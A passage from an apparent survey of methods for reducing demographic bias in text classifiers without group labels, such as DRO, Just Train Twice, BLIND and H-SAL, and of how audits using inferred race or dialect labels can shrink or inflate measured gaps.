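where $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\eta$ is a threshold, and $C$ is a constant that gets larger as the developer allows for smaller groups. Examples with a loss below the threshold have no effect, and the others count by the square of the excess. With a threshold of 0.5, four posts with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 2.0 contribute 0, 0, 0.25 and 2.25.

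The developer has to supply one demographic fact, a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the average loss of any group at least that large can't exceed the worst-case loss. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore lowers the upper bound on the loss of these groups, even those that nobody has named. The bound is close to a group's actual average loss when its members all have similar losses. It is far too high when a generally well-served group includes a few very difficult texts, and training may then concentrate on those texts.

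The researchers tested DRO on an autocomplete system for tweets. They trained simple next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets from the corpus of Blodgett and colleagues, varying the share of African American English from 10% to 90%. A thousand crowdworkers each used the system to retype ten tweets in either African American or Standard American English, then rated it from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate repeated retraining. For African American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%, with only a slight loss for Standard American English.

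The crowdworkers copied whichever dialect the researchers assigned to them, so the experiment measured how well the system handled a dialect, not how well it served Black users. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider DRO unsuitable for high-stakes classifiers, such as those for loans or admissions, because the "minorities" it finds may not be the groups that suffer discrimination. A hate speech classifier could have the same problem, since its highest losses might come from sarcasm or coded language, which people in any group can use.

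### Looking for errors with a pattern

DRO gives extra weight to any large loss, whatever its cause. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to restrict the extra weight to errors that have something in common. They train two models against each other. The *learner* performs the task. The *adversary* receives each example's features $x_i$ and correct category $y_i$, and gives it a score $f_\phi$ between 0 and 1. The scores determine the weights:

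$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, \ell(h_\theta(x_i), y_i), \qquad \lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j, y_j)}$$

The adversary adjusts its scores to maximize the weighted loss, while the learner $h_\theta$ adjusts its parameters to minimize it. If the adversary scores four posts 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, their weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8.

The adversary is a simple linear model, so it can't single out scattered individual examples and can only raise the weight of a whole region of the data, such as harmless posts with certain spellings. The method therefore assumes that the neglected group is *computationally identifiable*, meaning a simple rule can pick it out from the features and the correct category.

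Lahoti and colleagues tested the method only on tables of personal data, not on text. The AUC of the worst-served group rose from 0.867 to 0.881 for predicting income and from 0.790 to 0.798 for law school data, but fell from 0.674 to 0.658 for predicting reoffending. The method's assumption that groups can be identified from the other data may explain the difference. A linear model could predict people's race from the remaining data with 90% accuracy in the income data and 94% in the law school data, but only 61% in the reoffending data. The researchers also blame unreliable records of who reoffended.

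The method may work on text, since a simple model can detect dialect. But one short post usually reveals much less about its author than a row of income data does.

DRO and adversarial reweighting both aim to improve results for the worst-served group, which may not narrow the gap between groups. Suppose retraining cuts the false positive rate from 20% to 15% for group B and from 10% to 4% for group A. Group B is better off, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 11. Lahoti and colleagues defend this aim by arguing that a method that only equalises groups can do so by making the system worse for the better-served one. An organisation that has to meet equalized odds would still need another method.

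### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler procedure:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, but only briefly.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the *error set* $E$.
3. Train a new classifier on all the data, counting each example in the error set $\lambda$ times.

The second classifier minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(x,y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(x,y).$$

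The procedure assumes that a briefly trained classifier learns shortcuts that work for most examples. If many toxic comments in the training data contain the word "gay", the first classifier will probably flag harmless comments that contain it. Those comments go into the error set, and training penalizes the second classifier more heavily for getting them wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested it on two image tasks and two text tasks. The first text task uses Civil Comments, where the 16 overlapping groups are the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities. In the second, MultiNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its groups are types of sentence pair, such as pairs with or without a negation, rather than groups of people.

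| Training method | Civil Comments, worst group | Civil Comments, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.4% | 92.6% | 67.9% | 82.4% |
| A form of DRO without group labels | 60.5% | 92.5% | 68.0% | 82.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 69.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% | 78.6% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 69.9% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever labelled group currently has the highest loss. Liu and colleagues report that Just Train Twice achieves, on average, 75% of group DRO's improvement in worst-group accuracy. On the text tasks, it achieves 95% of that improvement for Civil Comments and 48% for MultiNLI.

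The Civil Comments result is less impressive than it looks. Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing toxic and harmless comments gives about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) likewise lists class balancing among the methods that can help neglected groups. Only about 8% of the comments are toxic, so much of the benefit may come from giving toxic comments more weight, which doesn't require an error set. The comparison also handicapped group DRO, which can't handle overlapping groups. The researchers therefore gave it only four groups, based on whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any identity.

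These groups are based on target attributes, so the experiment can't show whether the method helps Black or Muslim authors. The method still needs group labels on a small validation set, which the developer uses to choose the method's settings.

### When the labels are wrong

An error set contains every example where the classifier disagrees with the recorded category. In some of these examples, the classifier is right and the annotator was wrong.

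| Posts | Recorded category | First classifier's answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary posts | Correct | Correct | 8 | 8 |
| One harmless post in African American English | Harmless | Hateful | 1 | 5 |
| One harmless post that an annotator misread | Hateful | Harmless | 1 | 5 |

The total weight rises from 10 to 18, and each of the last two posts now has 28% of it instead of 10%. The extra weight teaches the new classifier to stop flagging the first of these posts, which is harmless, but also to repeat the annotator's mistake on the second.

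Giving extra weight to the first classifier's errors could turn a mild bias among annotators into a strong one. Suppose a training set contains 100 harmless posts in African American English, and annotators have wrongly labelled 30 of them as hateful. If the first classifier predicts the majority label, harmless, for all 100, its errors on these posts are the 30 mislabelled ones. With $\lambda = 5$, those 30 count as 150 posts, against 70 correctly labelled ones. The second classifier may well learn to treat the dialect as a sign of hate, although the first did not.

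It is unclear how often this happens in practice. On Civil Comments, the selection was coarse. The error set included 96.9% of the comments from the worst-served group, but only 7.8% of the comments in the set belonged to that group. Since the group made up 0.9% of the data, the error set must have contained about 11% of all training comments. The other comments in the set were not necessarily mislabelled, since they could be difficult or belong to other neglected groups.

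In another test, on bird photographs, Liu and colleagues replaced every example in the error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. This suggests that the mix of groups in the error set matters more than the particular examples, so a few random labelling mistakes may do little harm.

Lahoti and colleagues measured the effect of mislabelled examples by flipping a random share of the correct answers in the income data. DRO and adversarial reweighting did about equally well for women until 20% of the answers were wrong. Beyond that, DRO's results dropped sharply, probably because the researchers had set DRO to protect any group that made up at least 20% of the data, and the flipped examples had become numerous enough to count as one.

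Adversarial reweighting was less affected by random labeling mistakes because they have no pattern for a simple adversary to find. This helps little in hate speech detection, where annotators' mistakes seem to follow a pattern. If annotators mislabel posts in African American English more often than others, the adversary can find those mistakes as easily as it finds the classifier's own.

### BLIND

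Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, start from the easy examples instead. They train the main classifier alongside a small auxiliary model, the *success detector*, which receives the same vector for each text and predicts whether the main classifier will be right. It doesn't know the correct category. If it can still predict the outcome, Orgad and Belinkov reason, the main classifier is probably relying on a simple shortcut, and the example should count for less. The loss for one example is

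$$L = -(1 - p_s)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y.$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the main classifier gives to the correct category, and $p_s$ is the probability that the success detector gives to the actual outcome, success or failure. The developer chooses $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$, an example with $p_s = 0.9$ has a weight of 0.01, and one with $p_s = 0.5$ has a weight of 0.25, 25 times as much. With $\gamma = 0$, every weight is 1 and the method becomes ordinary training.

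The same loss also works with group labels. The auxiliary model then predicts the author's race or the subject's gender, and examples count for less when the group is easy to detect. Comparing the two versions shows how much missing labels limit debiasing.

Orgad and Belinkov made this comparison on Bias in Bios and on the tweet benchmark, where race labels come from dialect. Their test sets had the same mix of groups in every category. The table gives their results with BERT, and each gap it reports is the root mean square of the TPR gaps.

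| Training method | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, TPR gap | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.9% | 26.7 points | 86.4% | 13.6 points |
| BLIND | 76.1% | 24.0 points | 82.6% | 13.7 points |
| Just Train Twice | 76.7% | 19.4 points | 84.6% | 13.6 points |
| BLIND's loss with group labels | 76.2% | 12.4 points | 83.4% | 12.2 points |

On the tweets, BLIND achieved about a fifth of the reduction that the same loss achieved with group labels. On the biographies, neither BLIND nor Just Train Twice reduced the gap. Deleting names, pronouns and other gender indicators cut it to 12.3 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Deleting them doesn't require a gender label for each biography either, but the developer has to know in advance that gender is the problem.

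BLIND did better on other measures. It lowered the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women from 0.81 to 0.69. With DeBERTa, a different language model, BLIND also improved *sufficiency*, which measures how much a person's true occupation still depends on gender once the classifier's prediction is known. It lowered the score from 1.60 to 0.91, compared with 1.05 for INLP, a projection method that uses gender labels.

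The researchers also ran a control in which the auxiliary model learned random answers, which should not reduce the gap. In their full results for BERT on the tweets, the control had a gap of 25.3 points. This was not significantly different from the gap under ordinary training, but it was only 1.3 points larger than BLIND's. With DeBERTa, BLIND and the control both had a gap of 24.3 points in the full results, although the paper's main table lists 25.3 for the control. The evidence that the success detector itself reduces the gap on tweets is therefore weak.

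Orgad and Belinkov got more encouraging results in a separate experiment, which tested how easily a new classifier could recover race or gender from the internal vectors of a BERT model trained with BLIND. Recovery generally became harder as $\gamma$ increased, even though BLIND had used neither attribute.

BLIND's weak point is probably that it treats easy examples as biased. A tweet that says "best day ever" is easy to classify as happy because its meaning is clear. In the tweet experiment, the success detector gave a probability above 0.5 to the right outcome for 94% of the tweets that the main classifier got right and 22% of those it got wrong. In effect, BLIND mostly reduces the weight of tweets the classifier already gets right. Mislabelled tweets will often be among the classifier's apparent failures, so they keep most of their weight, and BLIND shares some of the weakness of methods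 that upweight errors.

Orgad and Belinkov think the failures also explain why group labels help so much. On the biographies, the success detector clearly reduced the weight of only 33% of the main classifier's failures, and the detector trained on gender did so for another 66%. A stronger success detector might narrow the gap. Unlike Just Train Twice, BLIND doesn't use group labels even to choose its settings.

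### Names as a training signal

The remaining label-free methods depend on information in the data that correlates with group membership. *What's in a Name?* (Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) uses the names in Bias in Bios. It converts each first and last name into a *word embedding*, a vector learned from the contexts in which the word appears, and averages the two. Names with similar social associations tend to have similar vectors, so the vectors contain information about gender and race, and perhaps age, religion and nationality.

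The classifier never receives the name. The name only affects a penalty that the researchers add to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(p,\, n \mid y = c)\big\rVert$$

For each occupation $c$, the penalty is the size of the covariance between the name vector $n$ and the probability $p$ that the classifier gives to the person's true occupation. Suppose the vector were a single number, +1 for typical women's names and −1 for typical men's names. If half of the surgeons are women, and the classifier gives the women a probability of 0.6 and the men 0.8, the covariance is −0.1 and the penalty for surgeons is 0.1. The penalty falls to zero when the average probability is the same for women and men. A second version sorts the name vectors into 12 clusters and penalises differences between the clusters' average probabilities.

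This design has an advantage over inferring gender from names because nobody has to assign a gender to Alex, and the trained classifier doesn't need names. If the penalty leads the classifier to ignore "she" and "her" when it recognises surgeons, a woman named Alex benefits as much as one named Mary.

The improvements on biographies were small, however. The cluster version reduced the gender gap from 17.3 points to 16.5 and the race gap from 5.1 to 4.7, while the average true positive rate fell from 78.8% to 78.1%. Deleting names and pronouns alone reduced the gender gap to 11.1 points, and adding the penalties moved it only to between 10.7 and 11.2. A stronger penalty reduced the gap to 5 points on the training biographies, but this improvement did not carry over to new ones.

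Results were much better on a table of income data, where the covariance penalty cut the gender gap from 29.9 points to 16.3. But that dataset has no names, so Romanov and colleagues invented them, choosing each one to match the person's recorded race and gender. This made the names far more informative than real ones. The race results on biographies are also limited because the researchers inferred race from names, so their test can't show whether the method helps Black people whose names are common among white people.

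Hate speech corpora rarely include real names, so most of them would need a signal other than names. Han, Baldwin and Cohn proposed one in *Everybody Needs Good Neighbours* (2023). Shao and colleagues describe it as an unsupervised method based on *data locality*, meaning which examples lie close together. The neighbourhood can stand in for the group when neighbouring texts share a dialect that the classifier handles badly, but they may share only a topic.

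### Self-descriptions as a training signal

Many websites let users describe themselves in a short profile. The Stack Exchange study by Shao and colleagues introduced a method called H-SAL in June 2026 that uses these profiles in place of group labels. It adapts spectral attribute removal (SAL), which deletes the directions in which text vectors covary most with a group label:

1. A language model turns each text into a vector $x_i$ and its author's profile into a vector $h_i$.
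2. The developer computes the cross-covariance matrix of the two, which records how strongly each component of the text vector varies with each component of the profile vector. With vectors that average zero, it is

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i h_i^{\top}.$$

3. A *singular value decomposition* splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions, one for texts and one for profiles, in order of how strongly they vary together.
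4. The developer takes the first $k$ text directions as the columns of a matrix $U_{1:k}$ and removes them from every text:

$$\hat{x} = (I - U_{1:k}U_{1:k}^{\top})\,x$$

Suppose four users have text vectors (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and single-number profiles 1, 1, −1 and −1. The first text component rises and falls with the profile, and the second is unrelated to it, so $\Omega$ is (2, 0). The first direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A classifier trained on these vectors can no longer use what the texts and profiles had in common. The projection also works on new texts by users who have no profile.

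H-SAL assumes that the part of a text which reveals the protected attribute also overlaps with the profile. That is plausible for someone whose profile gives their country, but it isn't guaranteed. Shao and colleagues derive a lower bound for the simplest case of three single numbers. If the text has a correlation of $a$ with the profile, the profile has a correlation of $b$ with the attribute, and no correlation is negative, then the text's correlation with the attribute is at least

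$$\max\big\{0,\; ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\big\}.$$

Two correlations of 0.8 guarantee only 0.28, and two of 0.7 guarantee nothing. The case for H-SAL therefore depends on experiments.

Shao and colleagues built a benchmark for this purpose from four Stack Exchange communities. The classifier reads a question's title and an answer, and predicts whether other users gave the answer a high score. No user appears in both the training and the test data. The researchers compared error rates across five attributes:

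- **Display name** is one of five clusters of similar usernames.
- **Gender** is an inferred label, based on users' display names.
- **Country** comes from the location that users enter in their profile.
- **Reputation** and **engagement** measure a user's standing and activity on the site. They are status signals, not protected attributes.

Each cell in the next table gives three TPR gaps in percentage points: with no debiasing, with SAL using the attribute's labels, and with H-SAL using only profiles. Each gap is an average over BERT and two larger language models, and H-SAL removed 50 directions.

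| Attribute | Stack Overflow | Mathematics | Super User | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | 4.9 / 2.0 / 1.3 | 4.8 / 2.8 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 4.4 / 2.9 | 9.9 / 9.1 / 6.2 |
| Gender | 0.3 / 0.8 / 1.5 | 2.8 / 2.8 / 1.4 | 11.6 / 11.6 / 10.4 | 9.9 / 9.8 / 9.5 |
| Country | 11.5 / 3.4 / 2.0 | 9.7 / 7.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 3.0 / 3.5 | 10.1 / 9.8 / 9.4 |
| Reputation | 8.6 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 11.8 / 1.8 / 1.7 | 8.8 / 3.9 / 3.2 | 9.8 / 4.9 / 4.9 |
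| Engagement | 7.7 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 8.5 / 2.1 / 1.8 | 8.4 / 3.1 / 3.6 | 9.6 / 3.6 / 6.5 |

H-SAL, which never uses group labels, has a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of the 20 comparisons, a larger one in five and the same in two. Removing 50 random directions changed the gaps only a little in most cases, so H-SAL is not simply removing information at random.

Much of H-SAL's advantage over SAL seems to come from removing more directions. SAL can remove only a few when a label has two or five values, whereas H-SAL can use a profile to remove dozens. When the researchers limited H-SAL to five directions, SAL had the smaller gap in 13 of the 20 comparisons. But removing 50 directions made H-SAL less accurate than SAL in all 20 comparisons, usually by one or two percentage points. The largest difference was for country in the Mathematics community, where H-SAL's accuracy was 57.1% and SAL's was 60.9%,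 on a task where guessing would score 50%.

The largest and most consistent reductions are for reputation, where both methods remove most of the gap in three communities. The gender results are much weaker. Without debiasing, the classifiers in the gender experiments were 54% to 59% accurate, and the Super User test set had 188 users of each inferred gender. If each user had contributed one answer, and half the answers were helpful, the 95% margin of error on a TPR gap would be about 14 points, so the drop from 11.6 points to 10.4 could easily be chance. None of the five attributes is race or religion, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about the groups that matter most in hate speech detection.

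H-SAL also has some of the privacy problems that label-free methods are meant to avoid. The developer doesn't need religion labels but does need each training author's profile, where some people state their religion. Shao and colleagues warn that others could misuse such methods to infer private attributes. Anonymised hate speech corpora don't come with profiles, so a developer would have to collect the profiles while the accounts still exist.

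### A few labels, or labels from elsewhere

A practical compromise is to label only some of the texts. A team might persuade 1,000 of the 100,000 authors in a corpus to state their race, then use those answers to debias the whole model.

Han and colleagues suggest *decoupled adversarial training* as one way to handle real datasets with few group labels. The adversary trains only on the texts with group labels, while the main classifier trains on all the texts, as in the workaround for biographies without an economic status label.

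A second approach uses the small sample to label everything else. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* describes one such method, called Spread Spurious Attribute. A first model learns to predict the group from the labelled examples, then labels the rest of the training data. Group DRO then trains the final classifier on the predicted groups. The developer needs to ask far fewer people for their group, but still infers it for the other 99,000 authors. Most of the ethical objections to inferred labels therefore apply again, and some of the inferred groups will be wrong.

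*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) presents a method that avoids predicting groups. It splits the training data in two, trains the layers that turn an input into a vector on one part, and retrains the final classification layer on the other. On image and text benchmarks, the method compared well with group DRO and Just Train Twice, including when only the validation set had group labels. Its only setting is how to divide the data between the two steps.

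Sometimes a developer has demographic information, for example from a data statement, but can't connect it to individual texts. Shao and colleagues cite an earlier version of SAL, from 2023, that handles this case. This version alternates between guessing which text goes with which attribute value and removing the directions that the current guess implies. Once the directions are found, the developer can discard the guesses.

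Labels can also come from another dataset. A 2025 extension of SAL finds directions associated with an attribute in languages that have labels and removes them from texts in a language that has none. Lahoti and colleagues cite similar work on transferring fairness between datasets when only one has group labels. This could help with the many languages without a labelled corpus, if the group shows up in much the same way in both datasets. A direction that separates African American English from Standard American English in tweets may not help much with job applications, where most people write more formally.

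## How far an audit with inferred labels can be trusted

A developer who trains without group labels still needs some labels to check whether the gap between groups has closed. For most hate speech corpora, only inferred labels are available, and the method of inference can change the result. Davidson and colleagues grouped tweets by dialect and found the "-a" spelling of the N-word mostly in black-aligned tweets. Huang and colleagues grouped tweets by the apparent race of the face in the author's profile picture and found that the same word was associated with white authors.

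### Dialect and profile pictures

Davidson and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on the words and short phrases in each of five Twitter datasets. The datasets came from Waseem and Hovy (16,849 tweets), Waseem (6,909), an earlier team that included Davidson (24,783), Golbeck's team (20,360) and Founta's team (91,951). They then drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets each from the black-aligned tweets in the dialect corpus, and did the same with the white-aligned tweets. They ran each classifier on these samples and, for each group, averaged the share of tweets it put in each category.

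| Training data | Category | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson's earlier team | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson's earlier team | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck's team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta's team | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
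| Founta's team | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

In nine of the study's 11 comparisons, the classifiers gave black-aligned tweets the negative label significantly more often than white-aligned tweets. The only significant difference in the other direction was for racism, a label that the Waseem and Hovy classifier gave to 0.1% of black-aligned and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets.

These figures are shares of all tweets, not false positive rates, because nobody had marked which tweets in the dialect corpus were abusive. The "-a" spelling appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, so a classifier that based its labels on that word alone would produce a large difference between the groups. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets with the same keyword. Among tweets with the "-a" spelling, the classifier trained on Davidson's earlier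 data labelled 58% of black-aligned tweets and 65% of white-aligned ones as hate speech, reversing the original difference. Among tweets with the word "bitch", the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones as hate speech, a wider ratio than before. Most of the other differences persisted but shrank.

The dialect model and the classifiers take the same words as input, so a single word can both put a tweet in the black-aligned group and cause a classifier to flag it. A keyword test can't remove this problem. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the possibility and say that settling the question would require true labels for both race and abuse.

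Huang and colleagues grouped users without using the text of their tweets. They sent each user's profile picture to Face++, a commercial service that estimates age, gender and race from faces. They sorted users by estimated race into Asian, Black, Latino and white, then merged the first three into "non-white" for their experiments because race is harder to infer accurately. The English part of the corpus has 83,077 tweets by 64,067 users.

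One paper ranked the English words that best predict an author's race and found that the N-word and "bitches" predicted white authors. The paper presents this as the opposite of what Davidson and colleagues found, and as a reason not to use text to assign authors to demographic groups. The two findings conflict less than this implies, because Black users could use the N-word more than anyone else while the average for all non-white users was still low. The tweets also came from hate speech datasets, which researchers had partly assembled by keyword, while Davidson and colleagues counted words in everyday conversation. The words that predicted non-white authors include "feminism", "freebsd" (an operating system) and a surname, which suggests that a few particular arguments on Twitter shaped the list.

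To check the photo labels, Huang and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to judge the pictures of 50 users per language. Measured against their majority vote, Face++ was right about race for 88.4% of users overall, gender for 94.4% and age group for 82.8%. Its accuracy on race ranged from 78% in Portuguese to 96% in Italian and Polish, and was 90% in English.

This check is only weak evidence that the inferred labels are accurate. With 50 users, an observed accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79% to 96%. The crowdworkers saw the same pictures as the software, so a misleading picture could mislead both. The Italian score is almost no evidence about errors on minorities, because Face++ labelled 98% of the Italian users white, and a random sample of 50 would include about one user it hadn't labelled white.

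The audit found fairly small racial gaps in English. The difference in false positive rates between white and non-white authors was 2.9 percentage points for a convolutional network, 5.6 for logistic regression, and 6.3 for the recurrent network. False negative rates differed by less than 2 points. These are absolute differences, so they don't show which group had the higher rate.

Huang and colleagues concede that the software's errors may fall unevenly on different groups, and that even their four original racial categories are too coarse and hide other minorities. They argue that a classifier that treats two groups of users differently is biased between those groups, even if the groups don't match their labels. This is a fair defence of finding a gap, but an auditor can't use it to establish how large the gap is for Black users.

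### The same classifiers with self-reported race

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) audited the same classifiers with both inferred and self-reported labels, which makes their study the most useful comparison. They trained neural networks on three of the datasets that Davidson and colleagues used. They then ran the networks on tweets from the dialect corpus with a dialect probability above 80%, and on 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race. Of the participants, 3,184 were white and 374 were African American.

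The table gives the average probability that each classifier assigned to a category, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Training data and category | African American English | White-aligned English | Gap | Black authors | White authors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's earlier team, offensive | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.2 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 6.5 |
| Founta's team, abusive | 24.6% | 11.4% | 13.2 | 10.8% | 7.4% | 3.4 |
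| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 17.5% | 8.2% | 9.3 | 10.0% | 8.4% | 1.6 |

The gap runs in the same direction in every comparison, so the dialect audits were right that Black users fare worse. But the gap by dialect is three to six times the gap by self-reported race. An auditor who presented the 20-point dialect gap as the difference between Black and white people would greatly overstate that difference.

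The proxy accounts for only part of the discrepancy, since the two corpora contain different people writing in different years. Still, the correlation between inferred dialect and self-reported race in the survey data was only 0.21. Many Black participants' tweets contained little of the dialect, and a dialect audit leaves those tweets out of its Black group.

Sap and colleagues also measured false positive rates by dialect on held-out tweets from the training datasets. The classifier trained on data from Davidson's earlier team labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% in white-aligned English. For the Founta data, the rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. These rates depend on annotators' judgements of what is inoffensive, and Sap and colleagues showed that such judgements change with the information annotators have. They asked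 crowdworkers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. With no extra information, 42.5% of the answers were yes. This fell to 33.1% when the workers saw the tweet's inferred dialect and to 30.1% when they saw the author's likely race. An audit that relies on the original annotations can therefore understate the gap.

### When wrong labels shrink a gap and when they inflate it

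The effect of labelling errors depends on whether they are related to the classifier's decisions. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of people labelled as group B who really belong to it, and the *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the same share for group A.

Suppose first that, within each true group, mislabelled people are flagged at the same rate as everyone else. The false positive rate among people labelled B is then a mixture of the two true rates, and so is the rate among people labelled A:

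$$\text{rate}_{\hat B} = \mathrm{PPV}\, r_B + (1-\mathrm{PPV})\, r_A, \qquad \text{rate}_{\hat A} = \mathrm{NPV}\, r_A + (1-\mathrm{NPV})\, r_B$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{measured gap} = (\mathrm{PPV} + \mathrm{NPV} - 1) \times \text{true gap}.$$

Suppose the inferred labels have a PPV of 0.80 and an NPV of 0.95, and the true rates in the two groups are 20% and 10%. The measured rates are then 18% and 10.5%, so the measured gap is 7.5 points instead of 10. An auditor who knows the PPV and NPV can recover the true gap by dividing 7.5 by 0.75, which is PPV + NPV − 1.

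A proxy's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much it shrinks the measured gap. If a proxy labels 90% of each group correctly and the groups are the same size, PPV and NPV are both 0.90 and the measured gap is 8 points. If group B is only a tenth of the population, the proxy is still 90% accurate, but half of the people it labels B belong to group A. The PPV drops to 0.50, the NPV rises to 0.99, and the measured gap falls to 4.9 points.

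The formula can also be applied roughly to the photo audit. The English corpus is about half white and half non-white, so an accuracy of 90% implies a multiplier of about 0.8, and the recurrent network's measured gap of 6.3 points would correspond to a true gap of about 8. The accuracy was checked on 50 users, which leaves enough uncertainty that the true gap could be anywhere from 7 to 11 points. These estimates assume that the software's mistakes are unrelated to the flags. That is more plausible when labels are inferred from photographs than from a dialect model, but it would be false if the people Face++ mislabels also write differently from the rest of their group.

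If the proxy's errors are related to the classifier's errors, the audit can instead overstate the gap. Suppose half of group B writes in a dialect, and the classifier wrongly flags those writers 30% of the time and everyone else 10% of the time. The true rate is 20% for group B and 10% for group A, a gap of 10 points. If the proxy labels only the dialect writers as B, the audit finds a rate of 30% for B and 10% for everyone else, and reports a gap of 20 points.

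Applying the formula here makes the estimate worse. If the groups are the same size, the PPV is 1 and the NPV is 0.67, because a third of the people labelled A are members of group B who don't use the dialect. Dividing 20 by 0.67 gives a "corrected" gap of 30 points, three times the true gap. The auditor would need to know how the labelling errors relate to the flags, which can't be determined from accuracy figures alone.

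### Cut-offs and probabilities

Many proxies, including the surname and location method BISG, produce a probability for each group. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, analysed two ways of using it. A *thresholded estimator* labels everyone whose probability exceeds a cut-off $q$, drops everyone else, and compares the labelled groups. A *weighted estimator* counts each person partly in each group. The rate for group $u$ is

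$$\hat\mu_W(u) = \frac{\sum_i P(A_i = u \mid Z_i)\,Y_i}{\sum_i P(A_i = u \mid Z_i)},$$

where $Z_i$ is the proxy information about person $i$ and $Y_i$ is 1 if that person gets the outcome, such as a loan or a flag.

An American regulator used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally that cost the company $98 million. Later research found that the method tended to exaggerate disparities.

Chen and colleagues use an imaginary town with two neighbourhoods to explain the exaggeration. The rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. A 50% cut-off gives everyone in the rich neighbourhood label A and everyone in the poor one label B. The first two lending policies in this table are theirs, and the third reverses the favouritism in the second. Each gap is group A's approval rate minus group B's, in percentage points.

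| Approvals in the rich neighbourhood (A / B) | Approvals in the poor neighbourhood (A / B) | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 80% / 70% | 30% / 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |

The thresholded estimator overstates the gap in all three rows because it moves successful members of group B into group A and unsuccessful members of group A into group B. The weighted estimator is exact in the first row, where neighbours have the same chance regardless of group. It goes wrong when neighbours from different groups do differently. Its error for group $u$ is

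$$-\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbb{1}[A=u],\,Y \mid Z)\big]}{P(A=u)}.$$

The covariance in the formula measures how much group membership and the outcome vary together among people with the same proxy value. If members of group A do better than other people with the same proxy value, as in the third row, weighting understates the gap.

Real mortgage data resemble the third row. Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million American applications from 2011 and 2012 that include self-reported race. Their only proxy for race was the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract. Thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the overstatement and left 63% of applicants without a label, up from 6.5%. For Asian applicants, who more often live in mixed areas,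 thresholding could err in either direction.

A lower cut-off did better on these data because two opposing errors happened to cancel, so Chen and colleagues warn against treating that as a rule. Without the true labels, an auditor can't tell which cut-off is best.

Thresholding can also hide a gap completely. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a prediction can be unrelated to people's most probable group and still depend on their true group. Suppose four neighbourhoods of equal size are 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% group B, and a classifier wrongly flags 30%, 10%, 30% and 10% of their harmless posts, regardless of the author's group within each neighbourhood. Labelling by majority puts everyone in the first two neighbourhoods in group B and everyone else in group A. Both labelled groups then have a wrongful flag rate of 20%, but the true rates are 23% for group B and 17% for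 group A.

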